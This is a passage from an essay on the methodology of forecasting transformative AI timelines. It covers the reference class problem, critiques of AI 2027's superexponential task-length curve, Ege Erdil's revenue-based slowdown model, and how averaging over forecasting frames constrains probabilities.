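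In the classical theory, which Laplace used, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and van Fraassen's cube factory shows that the share depends on how we divide up the cases. In the logical theory, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence we include. In the propensity theory, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so we have to decide what belongs to the set-up. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If they require beliefs to follow known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies. Those who accept any consistent set of beliefs avoid this choice, but they can't explain why anyone should rely on the resulting numbers. Hájek calls accounts that avoid the choice this way "no-theory" theories.

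Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional. A man has one chance of reaching seventy given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and neither is his unconditional chance. AI forecasts work the same way. If all we know is that 70 years of research haven't produced AI, the chance of arrival within ten years is 12.5% if we count years and 61% if we count research effort that grows by 10% a year. Both can be true because each describes the case differently. But Hájek concedes that anyone who has to make plans must still decide which probability to use.

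That decision isn't arbitrary. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's result and concludes that the real task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. Repeated predictions can help, because an insurer, for example, can compare several ways of classifying its customers with what later happens to them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistics can't solve it for an individual case. The first arrival of transformative AI is an individual case, so the nearest thing to repetition is to ask what each rule would have predicted in earlier decades. In the earlier comparison of the two clocks, the effort clock did badly on this test.

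### The case for giving no number

If every number depends on a disputed choice, forecasters could decline to give any. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, recommend this for the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by citing similar past cases, deducing the probability from a reliable theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's judgement. The first two work for asteroid risk, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Extinction through AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, which leaves only judgement, and they call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a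 quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the chart of results.

People who forecast when AGI will arrive can measure how fast computing power and algorithms improve, but they have to guess how much improvement AGI needs. Some estimates, such as Cotra's, use the brain's computation as a guide. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind such estimates far weaker than those behind asteroid forecasts.

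Their argument about track records applies to very low forecasts of any kind. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. Showing with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one of the two usual scoring methods and about a trillion under the other. So no realistic track record could show that 0.1% for AGI within seven years is a better estimate than 1%. A track record can separate 1% from 40%, though. If a forecaster gives 40% to each of ten unrelated events, the chance that none of them happens is only 0.6% by the forecaster's own numbers.

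Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these numbers in public policy, where governments must justify restrictions to the people they burden. Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy too. Hickman works at Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts. Aryeh Englander argued in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

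Englander's point also applies to timelines. Suppose a foundation can fund a project that will be useful only if transformative AI takes more than ten years, or one that is half as useful but helps immediately. The first project is better as long as the probability of transformative AI within ten years is below 50%. The foundation therefore doesn't need to decide between 5% and 30%, but it does need to judge whether the probability is above 50%, even if it refuses to publish a number.

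### The curve in AI 2027's timelines model

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* published a model to support their numbers. Their milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of their two methods used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, starting from 15 minutes in 2025. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work as the task length that would indicate a superhuman coder, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

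Both gave about 40% to an "exponential" curve, in which the task length doubles every 4.5 months, and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed how much the second curve does by itself. The doubling times shrink by a constant fraction, so even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

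4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, AI can complete tasks of any length in under four years, whatever the starting point and threshold. When a Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

If a working year has 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes and Lifland's is a little over 16. With a constant doubling time, reaching them takes 3.7 and 6.1 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching them takes 2.4 and 3.1 years. The choice of curve therefore roughly halves the time to Lifland's threshold. It also shrinks the gap between reaching the two thresholds from more than two years to less than eight months, although the thresholds differ by a factor of 80.

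The full model moves faster still, because it assumes that AI will speed up AI research and applies this speed-up to every curve, including the "exponential" one. When titotal ran this part backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. In the forecasters' preferred method, which is more complicated, removing the research speed-up delayed Lifland's median by four years.

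To show how little the data constrain the curve, titotal drew six that someone could defend by arguing that certain data points don't count. The dates are from June 2025:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
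| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the 2019–2025 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves now look wrong, at least on Jurkovic's threshold, since in August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still forecasting when an automated coder, a broadly similar milestone, would arrive. The exponential that doubles every seven months, the 2019–2025 pace, looks too slow, because METR's measurements from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview imply a doubling every 4.7 months or less. New data can rule out some curves, but the dates given by the remaining ones may still be years apart.

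Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, but they still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland conceded that the exact function was "fairly arbitrary" but defended its general shape, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. His updated model gave superhuman coders a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He said that someone very confident that growth in task lengths has no built-in acceleration would get a much lower figure, but still more than 10% if they agreed with the model's other choices.

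This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the whole forecast depends on the curve. But changing one disputed premise could still cut the probability by three quarters, and a sceptic is likely to dispute the assumed research speed-up too. Lifland acknowledged that so many adjustable parameters are a reason to distrust the forecast. He said he had tried not to tune them to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent.

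Some choices were also harder to see than the 10%. The preferred method appeared to extrapolate AI's scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who both helped write the scenario, had shared a graph from the *AI 2027* website as its prediction, but the graph didn't come from the model. Lifland agreed to correct both problems. The meaning of the scenario's main date was also unclear. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that one could debate whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode.

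### Erdil's slowdown

Ege Erdil, whose long median Ord had cited, extrapolated revenue instead of task lengths. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with roughly a 30% chance within ten. He started with the value of that automation. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home, and he estimated $20 trillion for the whole world. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

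Erdil thinks growth will slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but its growth rate fell tenfold after the dotcom crash. In his main forecast, the growth rate of AI revenue falls by about 30% with each doubling. He says the exact figure isn't crucial, because any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades.

A mild slowdown in growth delays the forecast date by only a few years, but a steep one delays it much longer. Suppose the threshold is seven doublings away and the first takes a year. With no slowdown, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 10% at each doubling, they take just under 10 years, and with a 15% fall they take 12. With a 25% fall they take about 20 years. With a 30% fall, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last, and all seven take 26 years.

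Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed so far. Fortune reported in August 2026 that its quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. Annualised, that is 5.7 doublings short of Erdil's threshold. If each doubling takes a year, revenue reaches the threshold in 2032. If the next takes a year and growth then slows as Erdil expected, revenue reaches it in about 2042. Over the past year, Nvidia's annualised revenue rose by about $50 billion each quarter, well above the steady $20 billion that Erdil considered too pessimistic, but one year of fast growth doesn't show when the slowdown will start.

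Several other premises also matter:

| Erdil's premise | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| AI revenue is the right trend to extrapolate | Labour's share of the US economy gives a century or more |
| Revenue growth slows with each doubling | 7–8 years if it doesn't slow at all; centuries if revenue grows by a fixed amount each quarter |
| Better software alone is unlikely to speed up AI progress tenfold (10% chance) | The near-term probability rises from 30% to about 60% if the chance is 50% |
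| AI needs about as much computing power as all human brains to do people's remote work | AI could be cheap enough to replace remote workers much sooner |
| The milestone is full automation of remote work | A median 30–35 years away or more for US economic growth above 5% a year |

The software premise matters because many short forecasts rely on AI that automates AI research and so improves itself quickly. Erdil doubts this because real research involves much more than coding, and experiments need computing power and data as well as ideas. He admits that these arguments "are not very strong" and that if they fail, such an acceleration is about as likely as not. The 60% in the table assumes that the acceleration would always bring full automation within the decade. Under that assumption, 10 points of Erdil's 30% come from the acceleration and 20 from everything else, which implies about a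 22% chance of automation without the acceleration (20 out of 90). If the acceleration has a 50% chance instead, the total is 50 plus half of 22, or 61%.

Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁵ for all of humanity. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹, a 2,500-fold gap that would take 11.3 doublings to close. At the seven-month doubling time that 80,000 Hours cites for global AI capacity, that would happen in 2031. If AI needed only a hundredth as much computing power as people do, it would have enough in late 2027. Erdil expects capacity to grow more slowly, and Ord and Demski both give reasons why the recent pace can't last much beyond 2030. Even with enough computing power, people might not know how to automate the work with it.

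The last row comes from a conversation between two Epoch AI researchers. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% a year, presumably driven by the spread of AGI, was 2055–2060. Changing the milestone moves his date by at least ten years, even though his view of the technology stays the same.

*AI 2027*'s superexponential curve and Erdil's slowdown use almost the same calculation, except that each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last in *AI 2027* and 1.43 times as long in Erdil's forecast. Little data supports either multiplier. METR had 11 data points when Lifland and Jurkovic made their forecast, and Erdil's main example is the dotcom crash. Both forecasts state their multiplier, so readers can replace it. Erdil's forecast is long but not confidently so, since his 30% probability for the next ten years is close to Ord's 40%.

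### A grid for the next ten years

The formula for several missing advances, P = (*t*/(*s* + *t*))*ᵏ*, can represent all three disputed choices of clock, missing ingredient and AI winter. Here *s* is how long researchers have already been searching, *t* is the number of useful years in the next decade, and *k* is the number of advances AI still needs. A forecaster who expects a stall can set *t* to five instead of ten. One who prefers to count research effort can measure *s* and *t* in effort instead of years. The last row uses effort, assuming that annual effort has grown by 10% a year since 2017 and will keep growing at that rate.

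| Start of the search | Useful years in the next ten | One advance | Two advances | Three advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (*s* = 9) | 10 | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| 2017 (*s* = 9) | 5 | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 1956 (*s* = 70) | 10 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1956 (*s* = 70) | 5 | 7% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 2017, counting effort | 10 | 73% | 54% | 40% |

Forecasters get more than 50% only if they start counting in 2017. They must also either expect no stall and think that one more advance is enough, or count effort and require at most two advances. They can get below 5% by starting in 1956 and requiring at least two advances. If they start in 2017, they get below 5% only by requiring three advances and expecting a stall, which gives 4.6%.

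The starting date changes the forecast most. With one missing advance and no stall, moving the start from 2017 to 1956 cuts the probability from 53% to 12.5%. With the start kept at 2017, requiring a second advance roughly halves the probability, and losing five years to a stall cuts it by about a third. Yet people argue far more about missing advances and stalls than about when the search began. Someone has a reason to start in 2017 if they think AI needs another idea as important as the transformer, which appeared that year, and in 1956 if they think the field has been seeking the missing idea since Dartmouth. Starting in 2010, with modern deep learning, gives 38%.

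These numbers illustrate how the choices change the probabilities and aren't a forecast. The grid leaves out the possibility that AI needs no new ideas, which would raise the probabilities, and the years companies would need to turn ideas into a working system, which would lower them. It also treats the number of missing advances and the length of the stall as known, though any forecaster would be unsure of both.

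### What averaging over frames guarantees

A frame here means one complete set of hidden choices. A forecaster who is unsure which frame is right can give each a weight and take the weighted average of their probabilities. If a frame that implies a 50% near-term probability gets a weight of 20%, the average must be at least 10%, because that frame contributes 10% and the others can't contribute less than zero.

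A sceptic who puts the probability for the next ten years at 1% can give a weight of at most 2% to any frame that implies 50%. To defend the 1%, the sceptic must explain why frames like the one with a single missing advance since 2017 deserve almost no weight, and can't just point to another frame that implies 1%. This is the best argument from uncertainty alone for a substantial near-term probability.

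But the forecaster must also justify the 20%, since the same calculation can support any alarming claim. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. A reader who gave that prediction a weight of 20% would have to accept a 16% chance of a landing, and nobody should, because the prediction comes with no evidence. Being unable to rule out a claim justifies giving it a weight above zero, but not necessarily one as high as 20%.

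A frame's track record can raise or lower its weight. Six decades of failed predictions cut the effort clock's weight from a half to 2%, so its 61% now adds only about one percentage point to the total. Few frames have such a long record. The frame with one missing advance since 2017 has hardly any, so its weight has to be based on evidence about current AI, such as how quickly researchers have closed the gaps that critics named.

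Giving every frame the same weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on which frames are on the list. The average of the 12 calendar-year figures in the grid is 14%, and adding the three effort figures raises it to 22%. The principle of indifference has the same problem here as in the cube factory, except that we are now applying it to the frames themselves.

The averaging argument is as good a reason to keep some probability on late dates as on early ones. Under Lindy's law applied to years, AI has a 58% chance of taking more than 50 years. If that frame gets a weight of 20%, the probability of arrival after 2076 is at least about 12%. The same frame gives a 95% chance that AI won't arrive by the end of 2030, so a forecaster who is 95% sure that it will can give the frame a weight of at most about 5%. Amodei's statement that AI smarter than almost everyone was almost certain by 2030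 therefore needs as much defence as a confident long forecast.

The weights also have to change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% weight to a frame that implies a 50% chance of arrival by 2036, and the rest to frames that imply a 1% chance. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the weight of the first frame should fall to about 11%. The forecaster would need new evidence to keep it at 20%.
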